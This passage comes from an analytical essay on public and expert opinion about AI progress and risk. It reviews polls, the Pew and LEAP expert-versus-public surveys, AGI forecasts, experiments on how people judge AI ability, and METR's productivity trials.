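Quinnipiac's phrase "could potentially threaten" covers even very unlikely threats, so a person who thinks the chance is one in a thousand could reasonably be somewhat concerned. The three AI polls give similar results when only the strongest answers are counted. In the Politico poll, 37% called the risk significant or the outcome almost certain, 38% were very concerned in Quinnipiac's, and 33% saw a high risk in the ABC poll. About a third of Americans seem to take the danger very seriously, and the larger headline figures also include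 people who chose a middle answer.

The options offered affect answers to policy questions just as much. In Politico's poll, 48% favoured pausing AI development and 31% favoured continuing it. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. Many people who support a "pause" would evidently prefer something milder if the pollster offered it.

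Sponsors may also choose questions that suit their cause. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, reports that voters chose mandatory safety standards "whenever it was an option, no matter the alternative presented". The sponsor probably did not distort this result much, because Quinnipiac, which has no such campaign, found that 86% of its sample supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development.

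Another weakness of agree-or-disagree questions is that some people agree with almost any plausible statement. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones. At least 21% must have agreed with both. It is sensible to hold both opinions, but a news report that quoted only one figure would give a misleading picture of the public's mood.

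People also tend to give more favourable answers about themselves than about society. In the ABC poll, 57% called AI bad for society, but 50% called it good for them personally. Fox News' *How do voters feel about AI?* found a similar difference among registered voters in November 2025, when 50% thought AI was a good thing in day-to-day life and 37% thought it was good for society. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of employed people were concerned it might make their own jobs obsolete. Both answers may be right, or people may find it easier to imagine others losing their jobs.

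### Prompted concern, and worry without knowledge

Pollsters who ask about extinction raise the idea with people who may not have thought about it for months. When Pew asked people to say in their own words what AI brings to mind, few mentioned anything alarming. Robots and science fiction came to mind for 8%, and another 4% gave a negative view of AI. This is not a fair test of fear, because Pew did not ask what worried people, but it suggests that the end of humanity is seldom the first thing they associate with AI.

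Polls that ask about several dangers together give a better idea of which ones people take most seriously. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that many jobs would disappear, 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions, and 54% that inequality would grow. Only 33% saw a high risk of extinction. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was the loss of jobs, including his own. He also brought up *The Terminator*, which he said people relate to.

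It is tempting to conclude that people worry because they know so little. Quinnipiac's March poll points the other way, because it asked people how much they felt they knew about AI and then compared their answers:

| Self-rated knowledge of AI | Share of adults | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned | Very or somewhat excited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 14% | 50% | 79% | 44% |
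| A good amount | 31% | 39% | 83% | 44% |
| Just some | 34% | 35% | 83% | 37% |
| Hardly anything | 19% | 31% | 70% | 12% |

People who claimed more knowledge were more likely to be very concerned and more likely to be excited. They resemble many insiders in this respect. The top row covers only about 200 people, so its figures are rough, but the 19-point difference in strong concern between the top and bottom rows is unlikely to be due to chance.

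However, these people rated their own knowledge, and nobody tested it. Members of Generation Z, born between 1997 and 2008, were among the most confident, with 64% claiming to know a good amount or a great deal. They were also the most pessimistic about jobs, perhaps because of their experience with the tools or because many of them are looking for a first job. The Searchlight quiz did test knowledge, and regular chatbot users did no better than everyone else at identifying what a chatbot does when it answers a question. Many of the people who told Quinnipiac they knew a great deal would probably also have chosen the database answer.

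Someone can say that AI is developing "too fast" without knowing how fast it is developing. AP-NORC asked people to judge what the pace should be, and about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast". That difference probably reflects their politics more than their knowledge of AI.

### Whether almost nobody is aware

In February 2024, four months before *Situational Awareness* appeared, Pew Research Center (2024) found that 34% of American adults had heard nothing about ChatGPT, 44% had heard a little and 22% had heard a lot. It also found that 23% had used it. Two years later, 87% of adults had heard of AI chatbots and 44% had heard a lot about them, while 96% had heard or read at least a little about AI in general. The share who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 40% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, then barely changed, reaching 48% in February 2026. Pew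 had shortened the question by then, and the 2026 survey took place well before the warnings of September.

Aschenbrenner meant much more by "situational awareness" than having heard of ChatGPT. But his estimate of a few hundred people is plainly too low for 2026 if it counts everyone who expects something momentous from AI. In the Politico poll, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, which would amount to more than 40 million American adults. Millions would remain even if most of them were exaggerating or thinking of *The Terminator*.

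The narrower claim that few people know what the best current systems can do may still be true. Two-thirds of Americans thought in 2025 that chatbots pass on stored answers, and hardly any named an agent as the first thing that came to mind in February 2026. But this evidence is indirect. To measure this awareness directly, pollsters would have to ask people which specific tasks a current system can complete and compare their answers with test results. All of these polls also covered only the United States, so they don't show how much people elsewhere have noticed.

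## Surveys that put the same questions to experts and the public

Experts and the public disagree about whether AI will be good for people and about how far and how fast it will advance. News reports often merge the two, although a person can expect enormous changes and dread them. Only the disagreement about AI's progress bears directly on the insiders' claim that the public does not see what is coming. The best-known survey, from the Pew Research Center, mostly measured hopes and fears.

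### Hopes and fears

In the second half of 2024, Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reported that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Among the experts, 76% thought AI would benefit them personally. Only 24% of the public thought so, while 43% expected it to harm them and a third were unsure.

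Pew also asked about particular areas of life. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of data on AI, gives the shares who expected a positive effect:

| Area | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 84% | 44% |
| How people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| The economy | 69% | 21% |
| School education | 61% | 24% |
| Personal relationships | 22% | 7% |
| News | 18% | 10% |
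| Elections | 11% | 9% |

The experts shared several of the public's worries. McClain and colleagues found that 70% of the experts and 66% of the public were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI. More than half of each group feared that government regulation would be too weak.

In Pew's survey, 64% of adults thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of experts. One would expect the reverse if the public simply failed to see how capable AI is becoming. The clearest exception was truck driving, where 62% of experts but only 33% of the public expected fewer jobs, perhaps because the experts had followed self-driving vehicles more closely. The public was more likely than the experts to expect losses among musicians, teachers and doctors.

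Experts may also misjudge the public. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told Wiblin that nearly 80% of the experts thought people in the United States interact with AI almost constantly or several times a day, while 27% of adults said they did. The experts could be right about usage, because people may not notice the AI in a navigation app or a news feed. But they may well think the public feels much more used to AI than it does.

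Polling by the Ada Lovelace Institute in London suggested that people can have considered views about what AI means for society without knowing the technical details. AI researchers tend to assume that people distrust AI because they don't understand it, according to a University College London survey cited by Roshni Modhvadia, a researcher at the institute, in Communications of the ACM's *What Do You Think About AI?* That is a common explanation for the gap in hopes, but Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll fits the institute's finding better, because people who claimed to know a great deal about AI were the most likely to be very concerned.

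### How Pew found its experts

No official list of AI experts exists, so the Pew Research Center built one from the authors and presenters at 21 conferences held in 2023 and 2024. Some were major research meetings, such as NeurIPS. Others covered AI ethics or the use of AI in finance, government or health care. Pew identified 8,377 people who seemed to live in the United States and emailed invitations to the 7,933 whose addresses it found. Very few replied at first, so Pew waited for the academic year to begin and offered a $25 gift card. About 13% of those it emailed completed the survey.

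Pollsters can usually correct for a lopsided sample by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, but this requires knowing the makeup of the whole population. Nobody knows that for AI experts, so Pew left the answers unweighted and warned that they represent only the people who replied. Overall, 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, but the figure was 63% among men and 36% among women, which implies that roughly three-quarters of the sample were men. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall figure would have been about 50%, which is closer to the public's 17% but still almost three times as high.

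The experts' views also differed by where they worked. Six in ten of those at universities had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Pew's experts are therefore a poor stand-in for insiders, since many of them work outside the companies that employ insiders and distrust those companies.

Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, criticised Pew for surveying only Americans and for relying on members of a standing panel. Their own sample has worse problems, since they recruited 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public through university email lists, industry contacts, social media and a website where people swap surveys. The survey still has a useful result about AI's abilities. Among the public, 74% strongly rejected the idea that AI can be creative, compared with 32% of the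 practitioners. Most practitioners also leaned towards rejecting it, despite working with the technology.

### LEAP and its version of the public

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a better source on the pace of progress. Since the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has asked the same people for numerical forecasts in repeated rounds. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds. The panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Only 20 worked at one of five leading AI companies, so LEAP is not a survey of insiders either.

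Two other groups answer the same questions. One is 60 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, most of whom finished in the top 2% of an earlier forecasting tournament run for American intelligence agencies. The other is about 1,400 members of the public. Most of them were unusually engaged participants in earlier research, and the institute weights the group's answers to match the US population.

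These volunteers are evidently not typical. In spring 2026, LEAP asked a question similar to Pew's about AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that 57.5% of the experts expected a positive effect, almost exactly the same share as in Pew's survey. Among the public, 42% did, compared with 17% in Pew's survey, so the gap between experts and the public was about 16 points rather than 39. Public opinion had not become more favourable in the meantime, so most of the difference between the two public figures probably comes from who took part or which answers were offered.

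The superforecasters were the most hopeful, at 69.8%. They were chosen for their forecasting accuracy, not for any connection with AI, which makes it harder to attribute all expert optimism to financial interest or to the kind of person who joins the industry. But their record comes mostly from political questions resolved within months or a few years, and nobody knows how well they judge what will be good for a country over 20 years.

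### How much progress each group expects

In the first three rounds, the public's median forecast implied less progress than the experts' in 71% of the comparisons. It implied more progress in 21%, and the difference was too small to count in the other 9%. "Progress" here covers the spread of AI as well as its abilities. Some of the median forecasts were:

| Forecast | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
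| US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 18% | 10% |
| US ride-hailing trips in autonomous vehicles, 2030 | 20% | 12% |
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, 2030 | 75% | 50% |
| Adults using AI for companionship every day, 2040 | 30% | 20% |
| Sales of newly approved US drugs that come from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 25% | 15% |

The summary of Stanford's report mistakenly gives the experts' forecast for work hours as 80%. The figure is 18% in both the body of the report and LEAP itself.

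Even the public expected rapid growth. Autonomous vehicles made 0.27% of ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024, so a rise to 12% would be more than fortyfold. For work hours, Murphy and colleagues showed the forecasters a starting figure of 2% from an early version of an economics paper, but a later version put it between 1.6% and 6.6%. People often stay close to a number they have just seen (anchoring), so both groups might have given higher forecasts if they had seen the later range.

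On some questions, the public expected more than the experts. According to Stanford HAI, the public gave higher forecasts for how much electricity AI would use by 2030 and for the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics, by then.

LEAP also asked about the overall importance of AI by 2040, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture; and level 10 is something as momentous as the rise of humans. In the summer of 2025, experts gave AI a 63% chance of reaching at least level 8, and the public gave it 43%.

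Nine months later, the institute asked again and compared the answers of people who had taken part both times:

| Group | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81 of a level. The superforecasters' answers changed most, moving towards the experts'. Superforecasters follow evidence as a job or a hobby, so their shift is modest evidence that the news in those months supported higher estimates and that the public had not absorbed it. But none of the changes was large, and three-quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

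Another question from the same round suggests that the public and the experts disagree more about AI's longer-term progress than about the next few months. It used METR's measure of how long a task AI models can complete. When the survey opened in April 2026, the best model could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about one and a half hours, with 80% success. For the end of the year, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. The superforecasters' median date for models reaching eight hours was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public.

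Together, the public's two median answers imply that models would double their range in eight months and then need about ten years to extend it by a factor of 2.7. The medians may come from different people, so it is possible that no respondent held this exact view. The experts' answers also imply a slowdown, but a much milder one. The pattern resembles Anthropic's comparison of its staff with the public, in which the two groups also differed much more about 2030 than about the present.

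### How far individual answers overlap

Expert and public forecasts overlap more than the difference between their medians can suggest. Murphy and colleagues calculated that if one picks an expert and a member of the public at random, the expert is only 16% more likely than chance to predict faster progress. If the groups were identical, the expert would give the faster forecast half the time, so a 16% increase means 58% of pairs, or 66% if the figure refers to percentage points. In either case, the member of the public expects faster progress in at least a third of pairs.

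Experts disagree widely with one another. A quarter of them thought that AI-discovered drugs would bring in most of the revenue from new American drugs in 2040, and another quarter put the share below 10%. The public's median answer, 15%, falls between the two. A quarter of experts gave AI more than an 81% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it less than a 30% chance.

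Individual experts were also unsure of their own forecasts. LEAP asks for a range as well as a single best guess, which allows the researchers to split the total variation in two:

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' central forecasts

Suppose one expert expects 10% and another expects 30%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. The variance within each forecast is 10², or 100. The two central forecasts each lie 10 points from their average of 20%, so the variance between them is also 100. Uncertainty and disagreement therefore each account for half of the total variance. In LEAP, experts' own uncertainty accounted for 49% and disagreement among them for 51%.

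The median expert thought there was a one-in-four chance that AI would assist with less than 9% of work hours in 2030. The public's forecast of 10% is well within the range that a typical expert considered possible, so it doesn't contradict a settled expert view.

### A vote share reported as a probability

LEAP's most widely repeated result needed a correction. The panel read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI could write prize-worthy novels, do years of research in days or weeks, and outperform any human software engineer. In the first version of their paper, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* also presented the figure as the experts' odds.

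The institute had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened, not how likely each scenario was. Critics pointed out that an answer to this question does not convert directly into a probability. For example, one expert might see a 25% chance of a breakthrough so obvious that the whole panel would choose "rapid", and otherwise expect nobody to choose it. Averaged over both outcomes, this expert expects 25% of the panel to choose "rapid". A second expert might be certain that progress will be mixed and that a quarter of the panel will call it rapid. Both would answer 25%, but the second sees no chance of the obvious breakthrough.

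The institute accepted the point and changed its wording. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to say that the world most closely matched the rapid scenario, and 28% to pick the slow one. One of the researchers defended the question's design, arguing that a forecast needs some way of being scored and that a panel vote provides one.

Critics also objected to the slow scenario, in which AI could handle about half of all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots could make coffee in some modern homes. All three choices looked ambitious to someone who expected less progress. The researcher replied that "best matching" covered outcomes slower than the slow scenario, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. This only partly answers the objection, because if forecasters disagree about whether a scenario describes the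 present, they may choose the same answer while expecting quite different things.

### Company leaders and the median expert

In some ways, the experts disagree more with the heads of the leading AI companies than with the public. Murphy and colleagues summarised the leaders' statements as predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI systems would be better than almost all people at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. He later warned of 10% to 20% unemployment within one to five years. LEAP's median expert expected white-collar employment in the United States to grow by 2% by 2030, which is slower than its past trend but far from mass unemployment.

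In spring 2026, the institute asked about AGI. It defined this as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system could cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming it did, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

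News reports that give only the year leave out the condition that AGI arrives at all. If there is an 80% chance that it ever arrives, and a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050 if it does, the overall chance by 2050 is 40%. By the same rough arithmetic, the chance is about 20% by 2039 and passes 50% in the late 2050s. A 20% chance by 2039 is too high for a careful government to ignore, but it is far from what the company leaders predict.

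Part of the gap may come from definitions. A company can announce AGI as soon as its own staff find a system impressive, while LEAP's definition requires a system to succeed in every office occupation at a reasonable price, and a sceptical panel to agree that it has. But Amodei's description was almost as demanding as LEAP's, so he and the median expert seem to disagree about what will happen.

Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and few of them were statistically significant. This is surprising if working in the AI industry leads people to expect rapid progress. However, LEAP has only 20 members from the leading companies, too few to reliably detect a difference between insiders and everyone else. Anthropic's own survey found a large difference between its staff and the public. The sharpest divide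 may therefore be between staff at a few companies and everyone else, including most people who study AI professionally.

The median expert could still be wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that the experts' forecasts for at least one hard programming benchmark proved too low almost immediately. The company leaders' views are not independent evidence either, because they have been raising a lot of money based on those views.

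### Surveys of AI researchers

Researchers were forecasting when human-level AI would arrive long before LEAP. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, finds that the estimates have consistently shifted earlier. The longest series comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported its first survey. By the autumn of 2023, the surveyed researchers' combined forecast gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2047, a date PYMNTS used in its headline *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*.

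That date depends heavily on whether the question asks about tasks or occupations. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The answers for occupations were many decades later. The two dates should be close, because an occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could do every occupation. The difference surprised the people who ran the survey. Respondents may have pictured the whole job of a surgeon or judge when asked about occupations, and something small and well defined when asked about tasks. Whatever the cause, the respondents cannot have had a firm date in mind.

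Like AI experts' answers, other people's answers can depend on how a question is asked. In a 2023 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to estimate the risk of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when they answered with a percentage. It was one in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning.

Repeated surveys are also hard to compare because they usually reach different people. If the average date moves, researchers may have changed their minds, or a different mix of researchers may have replied. The mix can matter a good deal: *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* found that respondents from Asia and North America differed far more than two separate groups of experts did. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes an early attempt to avoid this problem by surveying the same researchers again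 in 2019. Their forecasts for human-level AI had barely changed. LEAP uses the same method on a larger scale, so the small upward shift it found among the same experts is better evidence of a change in opinion than a larger shift between two different samples.

The dates researchers predict may also be unreliable. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* cites a long-term study in which political experts predicted worse than crude extrapolation, but also notes that progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been remarkably regular, and that an average of many forecasts is usually better than a single one. The study's finding is close to Aschenbrenner's advice to trust the trendlines. It supports relying on trends more than on experts, unless the experts have noticed a reason why a trend will break.

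### When the public expects AI sooner

The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, surveyed US adults in its AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. Typical answers put sentient AI and human-level AI only a few years away. Taken alone, this result would suggest that ordinary Americans expect as much progress as the company leaders do, and far more than LEAP's experts.

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, provide a useful check, because they put the same questions to 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024. They asked when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it could perceive or feel things from a point of view of its own. Some respondents gave a probability for a fixed year, and others gave a year for a fixed probability. The medians were close:

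| Question | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that such a system exists now (2024) | 1% | 5% |
| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year by which the chance reaches 50% | 2050 | 2050 |

Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between AI researchers' and the public's median forecasts of the chance that AI would have subjective experience by given dates. The public's forecasts were slightly higher for the near future and slightly lower for the end of the century. The clearest difference was that the public gave a median chance of 25% that AI would never have subjective experience, compared with 10% for AI researchers.

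Dreksler and colleagues note that respondents who had to name a year could not choose "never", which may have made the dates earlier. Any survey that reports a typical date only for people who name one has the same problem, because it leaves out those who think the event will never happen. LEAP avoids this by first asking how likely AGI is before 2100.

Answers also depend on how people understand the terms. Someone who already finds a chatbot as clever as a person may reasonably say that human-level AI is two years away. LEAP's definition rules out this reading by specifying 90th-percentile professionals and a cost limit. Subjective experience is separate from the ability to do jobs, since a system might have either without the other.

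Most of LEAP's other questions are about quantities, not about when a technology will arrive. A person can consistently believe that a thinking machine will exist by 2030 and that AI will assist with only a tenth of American work hours that year, perhaps because their own employer is slow to adopt new technology. An invention can exist for years before most people use it. LEAP's public respondents showed a somewhat similar pattern. They gave AI a higher chance than the experts did of solving a famous mathematical problem by 2030, but expected AI to be used less at work. The pattern is not perfect, because the public also gave lower forecasts for FrontierMath and later dates for eight-hour software tasks, neither of which depends on adoption.

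Expecting advanced AI soon is also weak evidence that someone has followed the technology. Yam told Wiblin that many people who described the risks of AI to Pew in their own words mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Someone who takes a date from such a film may be closer to Amodei's forecast than an economist on the LEAP panel is, without knowing anything about what current systems can do.

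## Experiments on how people judge what AI can do

Surveys record how much progress people expect from AI, but not how they form those expectations. Most people have seen an AI system do a few things and have to guess what else it can do. Several research teams have studied these guesses by showing people a model's answer to one question and asking how well the model would do on another.

### What people infer from one answer

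Keyon Vafa, who later led the experiment on planetary orbits, studied these judgments with Rambachan and Mullainathan in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They asked people on an online research platform to estimate the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a particular question correctly. They then showed each person how the model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks, and the team collected 18,972 such responses.

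For most pairs of questions, nobody changed their estimate. Vafa and colleagues used the responses to train a program to predict when someone would change their mind. The program predicted a 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one, so people seem to react more often to a model's mistakes than to its successes. In one example, a correct answer to a simple question about colour did little to raise people's confidence in the model's ability in chemistry, but a wrong answer was more likely to change it.

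This habit can make a more capable model less useful. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second does at least as well on any fixed test. But a user who has seen it handle multivariable calculus may trust it with all three subjects, and if the questions are evenly split, a third of its answers will be wrong. The first model makes no mistakes if the user gives it only arithmetic.

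Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight models. They scored each question as *b* if the model answered correctly and *α*(1 − *b*) if it didn't, where *b* is a person's estimate of the chance of a correct answer and *α* is the weight on errors. GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when *α* was 1, which represents a user who relies on a model when it is more likely right than wrong. It ranked last when *α* was 99, the value for a user who demands 99% confidence.

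That reversal is small. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4 scored 0.379 and Alpaca, a far weaker model, scored 0.392. Because errors carry so much weight, the score mostly reflects how much people doubted the wrong answers, and both figures imply that people gave those answers roughly a 60% chance of being right. This part of the study also used the trained program in place of people, and people who use a model for weeks see many more answers than one.

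### Expecting AI to find the same things hard

People may misjudge models because they assume that whatever is hard for a person is hard for AI. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) tested that assumption by giving 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test to adults and to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. The adults got 67% right and ChatGPT got 82%. ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems, regardless of how hard people found them.

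Another 911 people then predicted ChatGPT's results. They gave it about a 90% chance on the easiest problems, which was too high, and 65% on the hardest, which was too low. They also interpreted its results as they would a person's. Seeing ChatGPT solve a problem that 80% of people fail raised their estimates about 11 points more than seeing it solve one that 10% fail. Seeing it fail the easier problem lowered their estimates about five points more than seeing it fail the harder one.

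An example with invented numbers shows how this can mislead. Someone sees a model miscount the r's in "strawberry", as ChatGPT once did, and wonders whether it could write a certain program. Before seeing the mistake, they thought the model was equally likely to be a strong or a weak programmer. A strong one would succeed 90% of the time and a weak one 20%, so they put its chance of success at 55%. Among people, perhaps 1% of strong programmers and 10% of weak ones would miscount the letters. If the same held for models, the mistake would make the model ten times as likely to be weak as strong, and its estimated chance of success would drop to 26%.

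A language model receives tokens, not separate letters, so it may miscount letters even if it programs well. If strong models miscount 40% of the time and weak ones 50%, a miscount should lower the estimated chance that the model is strong only to 51%. The person who drops to 26% has reasoned correctly from a wrong assumption about how counting letters and programming are linked.

The same assumption can also make people expect too much. For example, an insider who watches a model prove a difficult theorem may conclude that it must be able to manage an office. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, 117 people repeatedly chose whether a person or an AI system should attempt a problem. People did better on easy problems (78% against 66%) and the AI did much better on hard ones (66% against 23%), so the best policy was to use AI only for the hard problems. After 60 rounds with feedback,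 34% of those who saw the AI with a name and a human manner chose it for everything, compared with 15% of those who saw it as a "black box".

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested real interest in a chatbot that gives parenting advice. They showed 905 current or expecting parents some of its useless answers. One group saw mistakes that a person might make, such as advice on where to install a car seat when the parent had asked which brand to buy. The other group saw stranger mistakes, comparable to answering that question with a brand of baby food. Afterwards, 49% of the first group and 39% of the second chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles. Only about 15 people in the first group (3.3%) and six in the second (1.3%) went on to use it, so the evidence on actual use is weak.

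An earlier experiment, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), likewise found that people expect an AI system's various abilities to go together, even after seeing evidence that they don't. These experiments don't show how well people judge the models of 2026. Dreyfuss and Raux warn that their ChatGPT results come from an older model. If a newer one fails mainly at what people find hard, the same assumption will help its users judge it correctly.

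### Knowledge without awe

Using data from several countries and six further studies, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that people with less objective knowledge of AI were typically more interested in having it do things for them. This is almost the reverse of what insiders often imply, that people would be more impressed by AI if they knew more about it. People who knew less were more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe when it did something that seemed to need distinctly human qualities. The link between knowing less and being more interested was weaker for tasks that did not seem to need those qualities.

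This finding complicates the insiders' story but doesn't refute it. Tully and colleagues report that differences in how capable people thought AI was did not explain the result, so people who know more about AI may want it less while rating its abilities just as highly. People can also want to use today's products without expecting rapid progress. The finding also seems to conflict with Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, in which people who rated their own knowledge of AI lowest were the least excited about it, but general excitement is different from wanting help with a task.

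Awe is poor evidence that someone understands AI, since insiders may feel it after watching a model do difficult work, while newcomers may feel it because they don't know how the work was done. Tully and colleagues suggest that companies might benefit from preserving some of AI's apparent magic, because explaining the technology could make it less appealing.

### Programmers who felt faster

Insiders often support their claims by describing how much AI speeds up their own work, as Shumer did. METR tested such impressions in a randomised trial between February and June 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and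 without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%.

The trial had only 16 developers, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. All of them knew their projects well, so AI probably had less to contribute than it would have for a newcomer. They had only moderate experience with AI tools, so they were not insiders in the strict sense. Still, the trial shows that skilled people can use a tool for months and be wrong about whether it saves them time. That is a good reason to discount testimony like Shumer's, but not to assume that every such claim is false.

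### The 2026 follow-up

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. By then, many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. In February 2026, METR (2026) published the results with a warning that they were unreliable:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
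| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the original 16, second experiment | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, second experiment | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates point to a speed-up, but neither rules out a small slowdown. METR thinks they are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back certain tasks. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to refuse.

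For example, if AI halves the time for four out of ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the rest, a developer who submits all ten will show a saving of 20%, while one who holds back those four will show none. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis, tried to allow for the missing tasks and developers and estimated a speed-up of about 20%, using assumptions chosen to favour a high figure.

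METR now considers it likely that AI speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. The slowdown therefore no longer describes current tools. It is unclear whether developers still overestimate the benefit, because the second experiment gives no reliable measurement to compare with their impressions.

Their impressions have become more favourable. In a survey of technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. The trial was recording a slowdown in March 2025, but it involved different people and measured speed rather than value. METR's staff reported smaller gains than any other group. METR suspects that they had its earlier findings in mind. If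 so, knowing about the error may help people correct for it.

Evidence from inside the leading companies needs similar care. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a note published by METR, Kwa (2026) inferred from this that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of the company's researchers. The inference assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before, which is doubtful if agents write longer programs than people do. Others at METR disagree with the inference.

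### Telling people what insiders believe

If the public is merely uninformed, telling people what insiders expect should change their views. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some of 2,440 American adults that "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no forecast. *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025) reports in its abstract that the earlier dates generally did not worry people more than the later ones. Overall, people who read a forecast were more concerned about unemployment than the control group, but they did not want different policies.

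The headline of UC Merced's press release, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), is misleading because the experiment tested whether forecast dates change how much people worry. Polls show that most Americans expect AI to reduce jobs. Participants may have doubted the forecasts, or already been about as worried as a short text could make them. The experiment did not involve an actual model, so it cannot show whether anyone changed their mind about what AI can do.

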